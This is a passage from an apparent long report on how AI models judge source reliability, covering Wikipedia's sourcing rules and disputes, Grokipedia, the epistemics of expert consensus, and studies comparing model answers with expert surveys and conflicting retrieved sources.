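Without deference, the model's answer would have depended on how well it evaluated the studies. If it did this well, it would have answered, both before and after the rewrite, that the studies found no link. Otherwise, the retracted study or the number of websites blaming vaccines could have misled it.

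A partly deferential model would have given the CDC's earlier statement substantial weight, then trusted the agency less on this subject after the agency reversed its position without new evidence. It could tell a parent that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and that the CDC's website now suggests otherwise but offers no good evidence for a link. If the parent asks which vaccines the federal government currently recommends, the model should still report the official schedule, including any changes made under Trump's order, because the government has the authority to decide what it recommends.

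## How Wikipedia decides which sources count

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also have to decide which institutions to believe and when to stop believing them. Their decisions affect language models because developers train the models on Wikipedia's articles, and AI search products often cite those articles.

### From verifiability to due weight

Wikipedia's verifiability policy doesn't let editors add a statement until a reliable source has published it, even if they are certain it is true. An earlier version of the policy summarized this as "verifiability, not truth". Editors may remove any statement that needs a citation and lacks one, and anyone who wants to restore it has to find a source.

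Wikipedia considers a source reliable if it has a reputation for checking facts. On history, medicine and science, editors usually prefer peer-reviewed work, but they also accept university textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers. They mostly reject personal blogs and forum posts, unless the writer is an established expert whose earlier work independent publishers have printed. Editors rarely count a source's errors when they judge its reputation for accuracy.

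Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, articles should describe every significant view that reliable sources have published, without taking a side. Each view should get space roughly in proportion to its prominence in those sources, a principle called due weight. A view's popularity with the public or with editors doesn't count. Editors usually leave out the views of tiny minorities.

In the bridge example, Wikipedia would disregard the forty travel blogs that say 1931. The city's website, which says 1932, would probably be acceptable. If the three historians had published their finding in a journal, the article should say 1933 and perhaps mention the city's date. If their paper were still unpublished, the article would say 1932. A blogger with photographs of the building records couldn't use them to argue for 1933, because Wikipedia also bans original research.

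Wikipedia starts from published authority and counts only the sources that qualify. Editors decide through discussion which sources qualify, and they call their agreement "consensus". These editors are volunteers and need not be experts on the subject.

These rules can keep out a specialist's correction even when it is right. Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian of Chicago's 1886 Haymarket bombing, described how this happened to him in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012). Wikipedia's article on the bombing said that prosecutors had offered no evidence connecting the defendants to it, but he knew from the trial records that they had. Editors rejected his correction because it relied on primary documents. After he published a book on the trial, they told him that his view was still in the minority among historians.

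Still, the editors had reason to be cautious, because they usually can't tell whether a stranger has read a trial transcript correctly, and cranks also arrive with documents and confidence. The rule delays some true corrections but blocks many false ones. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* also acknowledges the opposite problem, that false statements have entered articles because a reliable source published them.

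Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001, objects to due weight itself. In his 2025 reform plan, *Nine Theses*, he argues that Wikipedia favours the outlook of a Western ruling class that is "globalist", academic, secular and progressive. He would allow several competing articles on a subject, each written from a declared framework. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he adds that articles should not take sides on divisive topics even if one side dominates academia or the mainstream media.

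Sanger's rule would protect readers when experts in a field unite to defend a mistake. But it would also let politicians change what an article may state as fact. After the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, for example, the subject became more divisive without any new evidence of a link. Under Sanger's rule, editors might have had to present the link as an open question.

The Wikipedia Flood (2025), a blog that is itself hostile to Wikipedia, objects on more practical grounds that competing articles could be just as bad because the same biased system would produce them.

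Editors applying due weight can also disagree about whose views to weigh. In November 2025, Wales said that the article "Gaza genocide" fell short of Wikipedia's neutrality standards. As Wilmot (2026) recounts in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, Wales suggested saying that multiple governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Editors who had spent a lot of time on the evidence were angry, and one replied that Wales, who has no special editorial powers, was "just an editor". A tally of governments and a tally of scholars could support different opening sentences, and editors have to agree on which matters more.

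### The graded list

Wikipedia editors used to repeat the same arguments about the same newspapers. In 2018 they began collecting the results in a list of "perennial sources", meaning sources that keep coming up. The list covers only these sources, so editors can't infer anything about an outlet's quality from its absence.

Wikipedia's top grade for sources is "generally reliable", which editors give to *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. *National Review* and *Salon* are in the middle grade, where editors decide case by case. Editors should normally not use "generally unreliable" sources, such as *The Daily Wire* and *Daily Kos*. Below them are "deprecated" sources, including *The Epoch Times*, Occupy Democrats and the Russian state broadcaster RT. An editor who tries to cite a deprecated source may get an automatic warning. Blacklisting, a separate measure, blocks links,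 mostly to stop spam.

A source's grade can depend on topic and date. Editors consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

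To change a grade, an editor usually opens a formal discussion, called a request for comment, on a public noticeboard. Someone then closes the discussion and summarises the result, judging the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. In one discussion archived on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, editors chose among four options for *The Times* of London's coverage of transgender topics, starting with "generally reliable". According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, deprecation exists mainly to save editors the time of repeating the same dispute.

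On the talk page for Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, one editor objected that the list had grown too long to manage and that some grades were based on discussions that were more than five or ten years old or had only a few participants. An old grade may no longer be accurate if the newsroom has changed since.

The grades affect what articles cite. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023) found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median time a citation to it stayed in an article fell by more than two thirds.

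### The Daily Mail decision

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source that editors deprecated. They had been debating its reliability since at least early 2015, and one of them proposed a formal decision in January 2017. The discussion closed on 8 February with the conclusion that the paper was "generally unreliable". TheJournal.ie reported that most supporters of the restriction cited the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication.

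The decision generally prohibited citing the *Mail*, especially where better sources existed. CNN (2017) reported that editors also recommended an automatic warning for anyone who tried to cite it, and asked volunteers to review the thousands of existing citations. The *Mail*'s website was then the most-read online newspaper in the world, according to CNN, but its audience did not count in its favor.

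Some editors objected that the *Mail* was reliable on certain subjects and had perhaps been more reliable in the past. In their closing statement, reproduced in BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*, the closers accepted that the paper's historical reliability might matter and that it could be a source about itself. They expected such cases to be rare and told editors to use common sense. Other editors complained that equally bad sources remained in use. The closers answered that this discussion concerned only the *Mail* and that editors were free to open discussions about other sources.

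The *Mail* replied that in 2014 it had banned its own journalists from using Wikipedia as a source. It later complained that only 53 editors out of 30 million had supported the decision. Most of those 30 million accounts took no part in the discussion, but 53 people is still a small group to decide a newspaper's standing across a site with millions of articles. *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017) reported that *Mail* staff twice visited a relative of the editor who had proposed the restriction.

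*The Times*, quoted by Press Gazette, suspected that the editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. Will Oremus of *Slate* generally praised the decision but warned that bans are all-or-nothing even though credibility is a matter of degree. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, answered that the decision was not a blanket ban and that volunteers, not the foundation, set editorial policy.

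More recent decisions have been narrower. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism. They downgraded it to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but still rated it generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the US. The editor who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict and had not retracted it. The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The foundation again declined to intervene.

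Misconduct can change a source's standing on Wikipedia. In February 2026, editors blacklisted archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after it used its traffic to attack another website and altered some of its saved pages. An archive is useful as evidence only if its copies match the originals. Editors then began removing about 695,000 links to archive.today.

### Is the list politically biased?

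In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger calls the perennial sources list one-sided and says editors treat it as strict policy, although it has no such official status. He wants editors to allow citations to the outlets it excludes. Olohan (2025), writing for the Media Research Center, a conservative group, makes a similar charge in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*. The blog The Wikipedia Flood agrees that editors exclude valid conservative sources, but opposes abolishing the list because it also keeps out MintPress News and Al Mayadeen, which the blog regards as propaganda.

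The most striking figures come from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated. Hoft (2026), in *Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites*, counted 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets as allowed, compared with 2 of 75 right-leaning ones. However, The Gateway Pundit chose which outlets to count and how to classify them. Even with a fair sample, a study would have to compare equally accurate outlets to distinguish political prejudice from a difference in accuracy.

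In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2024) used a dataset of about 30 million citations and found that the news sources editors cite lean moderately liberal, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability. This is better evidence of a political tilt than a count of banned sites, but it depends on outside reliability ratings, and the raters may share the editors' blind spots.

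Studies of bias in the articles' wording have mixed results. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by looking for phrases typical of Democratic or Republican politicians. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but they were also longer, and bias per word was nearly the same. Heavily revised articles tended to become less biased than *Britannica*'s. Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, found that articles mention right-leaning US politicians somewhat more negatively, but found no such pattern for British members of parliament. The negative wording could reflect either bias or what those politicians did.

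In 2026, Sanger tried to organise support for changing the rules. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that editors banned him in June for canvassing, or recruiting people from outside Wikipedia to influence a discussion. Sanger denies it and calls the process a kangaroo court. In *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, a longtime editor's defence of the ban, Gustafson (2026) replies that the rules allowed Sanger's proposed project but not the way he promoted it.

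The rule against canvassing makes sense because the votes of fifty people recruited by one person, much like the beliefs of the followers of Goldman's guru, may add little evidence. But the rule also makes it harder for people who feel excluded to change who takes part.

On 27 August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, Republicans who chair the US House oversight committee and one of its subcommittees, opened an inquiry into organised attempts to bias Wikipedia's articles. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records of how it handled such attempts, including information that could identify editors Wikipedia had disciplined. The foundation said it welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions and discuss how it protects the integrity of information on the site.

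Coordinated manipulation is a real danger, and Congress has a legitimate interest in the role foreign governments play in it. But the demand for identities could discourage honest editors from working on disputed subjects, particularly after what happened to the family of the editor who challenged the *Mail*.

### Knowledge that nobody has published

Critics also say that Wikipedia inherits the gaps in what publishers and journalists cover. In May 2018, a reviewer rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show enough independent coverage of her. She won a Nobel Prize that October. Katherine Maher, who then ran the Wikimedia Foundation, replied that Wikipedia reflects the world's biases and doesn't cause them. That fairly describes how the gap arises, but a model or reader relying on Wikipedia still ends up with it.

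Wikipedia's reliance on published sources is especially a problem for communities that pass on knowledge by speech. In a 2011 project called *People are Knowledge*, Achal Prabhala and colleagues recorded people in India and South Africa describing local practices, such as children's games, and proposed citing the recordings. Some editors objected that this was original research. Letting people cite interviews they recorded themselves would also let hoaxers do so.

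The existing rules allow a partial remedy. The verifiability policy counts material in publicly accessible archives as published, so a library or university could collect and check oral histories that editors might then cite. The community would still need an institution willing to do that work.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grokipedia has no public noticeboard where people can argue that a source deserves a different grade.

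*What Did Elon Change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's early articles with Wikipedia's. Many closely followed the Wikipedia versions, and some carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Articles without that notice were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times.

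Using Wikipedia's grades to judge a rival that rejects them is somewhat circular. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used quality ratings from outside researchers, and again found that Grokipedia cited more low-quality sites. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, which gives them more room for bad citations. The study measured the quality of the sources, not the accuracy of the articles, which can cite a poor source for a true statement.

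Grokipedia replaces Wikipedia's volunteers with a model, Grok, which moves the choice of sources into Grok's training and instructions, where outsiders can't follow the reasoning. Much of Grokipedia also derives from Wikipedia, so when the two agree, Grokipedia is often repeating Wikipedia.

By autumn 2026, Wikipedia's editors had deprecated Grokipedia as a source. Other AI systems had already begun to use it. In January 2026, *The Guardian* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions.

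### How accurate is Wikipedia?

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005 and is now mainly of historical interest. The journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Britannica* without saying which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*. *Britannica* objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers excerpts and text it had rearranged, but *Nature* stood by its results.

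Later results depended heavily on the subject and the standard of comparison. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, checked articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks. Their information matched the textbooks 99.7% of the time but included only 83.8% of what the textbooks covered. Rector (2008) compared nine history articles with other reference works and found Wikipedia 80% accurate, compared with 95% to 96% for the others. Nine articles are too few to judge a whole encyclopedia, and both studies would count an error as correct if the reference works shared it.

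Semnani and colleagues (2025) avoided part of that problem by checking Wikipedia against itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, they used a language model to search for contradictions and had people confirm them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The method can't detect a mistake that every article repeats consistently.

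### Circular citation

A mistake on Wikipedia can also acquire a respectable source later. In 2008, an American teenager, Dylan Breves, added a joke to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, claiming that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers picked up the name. Wikipedia's article then cited a 2010 story in *The Telegraph* as evidence for it, as Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

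Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia. But journalists don't always disclose where they found a detail, so an editor who checks a citation can find an established newspaper that supports the claim and no sign that the newspaper took it from Wikipedia.

A newspaper that copies a claim from Wikipedia without checking it adds no evidence, but a reader who thinks the two are independent will count the claim twice.

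A model that searches the web can make the same mistake if it finds both the article and the newspaper story. Deduplication of pretraining data may also miss the newspapers' reworded versions of the error.

Circular sourcing can also start with a model's mistake. A website publishes the mistake, an editor cites the website in a Wikipedia article, and developers train the next model on the article. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran detection software on new English articles from August 2024. It flagged more than 5% as AI-written, at a setting that had flagged only 1% of articles from before AI writing tools were common. AI-written text isn't necessarily false, but if its author didn't check the citations, later models may learn any errors in it.

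Repeated training on model output can also erase rare information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained on Wikipedia text and trained each later version on the previous one's output. Unusual content tended to disappear, and the text eventually became nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller. Real training sets mix old and new text, so they are more likely to preserve particular errors than to cause complete collapse.

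The errors can also affect how developers measure progress. Semnani and colleagues found that contradictions in Wikipedia had carried over into 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a set of claims researchers use to test automated fact-checking. On those examples, a system could find good evidence in Wikipedia for its answer and still be marked wrong because the test's creators had relied on a different article.

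## When expert consensus deserves belief

Wikipedia gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. On scientific questions, this usually favours the view most experts hold. A developer could go further and have a model repeat the expert consensus whenever there is one. Someone would then have to decide who the experts are, how many of them must agree, and on which claim.

### Who agrees, how many, and on what

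The level of agreement among experts can depend on who counts as an expert. In *Consensus revisited* (2021), Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed Earth scientists about climate change and received 2,780 replies. About 91% said that the planet was warming mostly because of human activity. The figure was 98.7% among 153 confirmed climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in five years.

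A loose definition of "scientist" can help dissenters. The Discovery Institute, a US group that opposes evolutionary theory, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who doubt the theory, including surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), point out that a definition this broad covers at least 10 million people, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. The signatures don't prove that level of agreement, because nobody asked the other 9,999,000 people for their view. Five hundred dissenters from one small specialist field would be more significant.

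The philosopher Aviezer Tucker holds that experts have a consensus only if none of them dissents. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), thinks this is too strict for any large field. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but a 99% chance that at least 90 do. Miller says there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, because medicine and teaching rely on the claim and the few dissenters have been pushed to the margins. An intolerant field could also push its critics to the margins, so this test can show that a consensus exists but not that it is right.

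Small changes in wording can matter more than either of these choices. In June 2023, Vickers and colleagues asked scientists whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, 78% agreed. Six months later the researchers asked CONICET's scientists whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease, and 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. Answers to the first version may have reflected views on certainty as well as on viruses. But fewer people answered the second time, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

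### Miller's three conditions

Miller argues that a consensus deserves belief when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. They might instead have been lucky, been misled by the same thing, or agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading US geneticists signed a joint report on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

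To rule out such explanations, Miller first requires that the experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. At a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a text partly because its key terms, such as "reproductive rights", could be read in different ways. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what the theory implies about reality, so their consensus covers its predictions but not its interpretation.

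Miller also requires several kinds of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion. A pattern that appears under different types of microscope is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them. The three historians who date the bridge's opening to 1933 fall short of this requirement because they all read the same building records. A dated newspaper report of the first cars crossing it would strengthen their case more than a fourth historian reading those records.

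Miller's remaining condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. If tobacco companies had helped fund every study, their money might explain the agreement better than the facts do. Miller would want publicly funded researchers and non-smokers to reach the same conclusion.

Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes an objection from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can prevent biased interpretation even when the group is not diverse, and that too much diversity can make the interpretation looser. He may be right about readers who can check how researchers applied those methods, but other readers can usually find out who paid for a study more easily than whether the researchers analysed it properly.

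All three conditions are matters of degree, and a consensus that fails them may still be correct. If its supporters have excellent evidence, that evidence is the reason to believe the claim, and the number of experts who accept it adds no further support.

### Climate science and stomach ulcers

The consensus that humans are causing most of the current warming fits Miller's conditions well. Climate scientists share definitions and methods for measuring temperature. Laboratory experiments show that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and instruments show that the oceans are gaining heat. Satellites show that the lower atmosphere has warmed and the upper atmosphere has cooled, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

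The agreement also includes people with different national and financial interests. Governments, including those of oil exporters, approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the temperature records, reanalysed them with funding partly from a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had concluded that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. Scientists are probably less diverse politically, since in many countries they lean left. That is a better reason to be cautious about the policies they prefer than about their account of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation.

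The historian Naomi Oreskes defends the climate consensus by pointing to the theory's merits, such as that it has made successful predictions and survived attempts to refute it. Miller replies that these merits would make the theory just as credible if only a minority of scientists accepted it. Oreskes's argument gives a good reason to believe the theory, but it doesn't explain why agreement among scientists should count as further evidence.

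The consensus on stomach ulcers was wrong for about thirty years. From the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused them. Miller attributes this partly to a 1954 paper by Eddy Palmer, a prominent researcher who had looked for bacteria in stomach tissue and found none. Doctors also generally believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies had little reason to support a bacterial explanation, because a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* and developed an inflamed stomach. He and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing the bacterium's role in ulcers.

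Miller uses this case to show that unrelated pressures can all push experts towards the same mistake. The case also shows how hard his conditions are to apply in advance. The evidence against bacteria depended heavily on one influential study, and the field had neglected earlier reports of bacteria in the stomach. But by the late 1970s the acid theory also had good evidence, since drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, although the ulcers often came back. A careful outsider might reasonably have decided that the consensus met Miller's conditions.

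An outsider could more easily have questioned the rejection of continental drift, because comparing countries would have shown that the consensus was partly regional. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the US, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the idea, while those in South Africa were more open to it.

### What past failures prove

Expert consensus was wrong about ulcers and continental drift, and critics often cite these cases as reasons to distrust experts in general. But estimating how often consensus is wrong also requires counting the times it was right. Twenty failures would be a 50% error rate among 40 consensuses, but 0.2% among 10,000. Nobody has compiled a list of all these consensuses, and history books are more likely to include a dramatic reversal than another confirmation that blood circulates.

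*A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, found 363 articles in one leading journal that tested an established medical practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 articles (40%) and supported it in 138. This is worrying for common treatments with little evidence behind them. But 40% isn't the error rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and many of these practices would have failed Miller's requirement for several kinds of evidence.

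Even a high error rate among experts wouldn't make a particular dissenter credible. If experts were wrong 10% of the time and five rival theories were equally likely to be right in those cases, each would have a 2% chance of being right.

### Counting papers

One way to measure a consensus is to count the positions scientists take in their publications. Oreskes (2004), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003. She judged that 75% accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans were changing the climate. The other 25% took no position, and none disagreed. The social scientist Benny Peiser claimed to have found 34 abstracts that rejected or doubted the consensus, but later withdrew most of that claim.

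In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts and found that 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. When authors rated their own papers, the share was almost the same.

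David Legates and colleagues (2015) objected that only 41 of the abstracts, or 0.3%, explicitly said that humans had caused most of the recent warming. They counted a narrower claim than Cook did and divided by a larger number of abstracts. Their result doesn't show that the other authors disagreed, since few scientists use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. But Legates and colleagues were right that many of Cook's endorsements didn't say how much of the warming was human-caused. The economist Richard Tol (2014) argued that rating errors had inflated Cook's result and that the true figure was nearer 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction assumed about 300 rejecting papers that nobody had found. Tol accepted that the consensus was strong.

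Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 more recent papers and found four sceptical of human-caused warming. They concluded that agreement exceeded 99%. David Dentelski and colleagues (2023) objected to counting papers with no position as agreement. The objection is fair, but the figure was still above 99% when Lynas and colleagues left those papers out.

Paper counts can also mislead because a scientist with fifty papers has fifty times the influence of a scientist with one. Software can avoid some of the subjective rating by looking for clusters in the citations between papers, assuming that a citation usually signals agreement. According to Miller's review, critics found different clusters once they separated approving citations from disapproving ones, but this sorting brought back the human judgement that the software was meant to remove.

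### Asking scientists

A survey can put one exact statement to many scientists at once. For the survey by Vickers and colleagues, an academic at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed colleagues a question that took about ten seconds to answer. Of the 20,085 scientists invited, 6,807 replied, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with about 25% for the earlier survey by Myers and colleagues.

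Of all respondents, 93.2% agreed that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 beyond reasonable doubt. Among physicists, 93.5% agreed. The remaining 7% did not necessarily reject the claim. Some may have thought that science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt, and one explained that the virus only triggered a disease with many causes. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest using 93% as a baseline, so that about the same level of agreement in a similar survey on another subject would count as a solid consensus.

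People who don't reply are still a problem. Agreement was 95.2% halfway through the survey, before a reminder went out, so only about 89% of later respondents agreed. Those who never answered might have agreed even less often.

### The Lehrer–Wagner model

Most surveys count every expert equally, although some experts are better than others. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), proposed letting experts weight each other's opinions. Each expert divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves, and replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the group's opinions. They repeat this until the opinions converge.

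Suppose Ana thinks a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true and Ben thinks 0.3. Ana gives a weight of 0.6 to herself and 0.4 to Ben. Ben gives 0.8 to himself and 0.2 to Ana. After one round, their opinions are:

Ana = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Ben = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The next round gives 0.564 and 0.468, and the one after gives about 0.526 and 0.487. The gap shrinks by 60% each time, and both opinions approach 0.5.

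The final answer can also be found directly from each expert's overall influence. Ana's influence is the weight she receives from each person multiplied by that person's influence:

Ana's influence = 0.6 × Ana's influence + 0.2 × Ben's influence

Ben's influence must therefore be twice Ana's. Since the two add up to 1, Ana has 1/3 and Ben 2/3, and the result is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. PageRank uses the same kind of calculation, with links in place of the experts' weights and random jumps added. In both, approval counts for more when it comes from a source that others approve of.

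In this model, stubborn experts have more influence on the result. If Ben gave himself a weight of 0.98 and Ana only 0.02, the result would fall to about 0.33, whether or not Ben knew more. The experts will also converge under almost any weights, as long as enough of them give each other some weight. They do this without any new evidence, so their agreement is no sign that they are right.

Averaging can also waste evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben each start by giving a claim a probability of 0.5, and separate experiments of equal quality move each of them to 0.7. Any weighted average of their probabilities is still 0.7, but combining the two experiments with Bayes' rule gives about 0.84.

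Miller doubts that models with such idealised experts reveal much about real scientific communities, where people have careers to protect and see different evidence. In a reply that Miller's review describes, the philosopher Luca Gasparri thinks that the model explains how a group builds trust and combines its beliefs, which Miller's conditions do not. But if the experts begin with bad judgements of each other, the model builds those judgements into its answer.

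### When there is no consensus to follow

Experts disagree on some questions. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to extract opinions from research on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Support for competing explanations of their superconductivity varied between families of material and shifted after major discoveries. An accurate answer would specify the material and the date, and give the main rival explanations. The extracted opinions stayed similar when the researchers changed the prompt or the model, but a stable summary can repeat a bias in the literature.

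Other questions combine facts with values. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) tested models' votes on policies with a relatively stable expert consensus, including water fluoridation, the safety of genetically modified organisms and the need to cut carbon emissions. Dentists can establish how much fluoride reduces tooth decay, but their expertise doesn't settle whether a city should add it to everyone's water over some residents' objections. Climate scientists can estimate the damage from another degree of warming, but how much people today should pay to prevent it is partly an ethical question. A model could defer to experts on these estimates and still present the policies as choices.

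A field can also attract people who already believe its central claim. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, compared with 14.6% of all the philosophers in the main sample. The specialists know the arguments best, but religious people are more likely to choose the subject. If belief led them to the field, their agreement is weak evidence for the arguments. One can check for this by asking specialists what they believed before they trained, or by asking experts in neighbouring fields. Climate science does well on the second check, since even Earth scientists as a whole reached 91% agreement.

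### How models compare with surveyed experts

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with panels of leading economists on 885 statements about economics. The models chose from the same five answers as the economists, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers checked how often each model gave the economists' most common answer. Scores ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The economists themselves matched their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models scored higher.

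Exact matching also penalises caution. The economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models 0.1%, so the models were almost certain to miss whenever it was the economists' most common answer. When the researchers also accepted the answers next to the most common one, scores rose to between 78.0% and 96.6%.

The models made larger errors where economists disagreed more. Most of the apparent increase in errors on more recent questions disappeared once Gürdal and Torul controlled for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists. "Error" is slightly misleading here, because the most common answer to a divided question may have the support of only 40% of the panel, and a model that picks another answer could be right about the economics.

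The models' confidence is harder to justify. It averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists, and Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 despite having the lowest score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably less confident on divisive questions, but Grok 4.1 was only slightly less so. Gürdal and Torul left optional reasoning modes off, and developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

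Models can also exaggerate how much philosophers agree. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models simulate 277 real philosophers, and the simulated ones agreed with each other too much. The models seemed to assume that specialists in the same area think alike. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports a similar finding by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave several models a large survey of his profession. The models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. They also favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat, which is partly a question of value.

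In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a model impersonated 535 scholars who had answered a survey about science and reality. On average, the simulated views were similar to the real ones, among both physicists and philosophers of science. But a simulation could match the average and still leave out most of the disagreement, so someone who asked such a model whether philosophers agree could hear about a consensus that doesn't exist.

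Models seem fairly likely to defend a strong consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three open models responded to users sceptical about climate change, vaccines or evolution. The models did not present the two sides as equally credible.

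## What models do when retrieved sources disagree

Retrieved pages that contradict each other put pressure on a model's answer, as a sceptical user does. Researchers have mostly studied these contradictions with invented facts, so that models can't answer from memory and any change in the answer must come from how the researchers present the sources.

### Government, newspaper, individual

Schuster and colleagues invented 373 people, buildings, companies and other subjects. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory descriptions. They put every description in a table so that writing style wouldn't affect the result. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts, and asked models a multiple-choice question about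 the disputed detail, showing each pair in both orders.

The 13 models, which had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, were all ones that anyone can download. The researchers could therefore read the probability a model gave to each answer as well as its final choice. They defined source preference as:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

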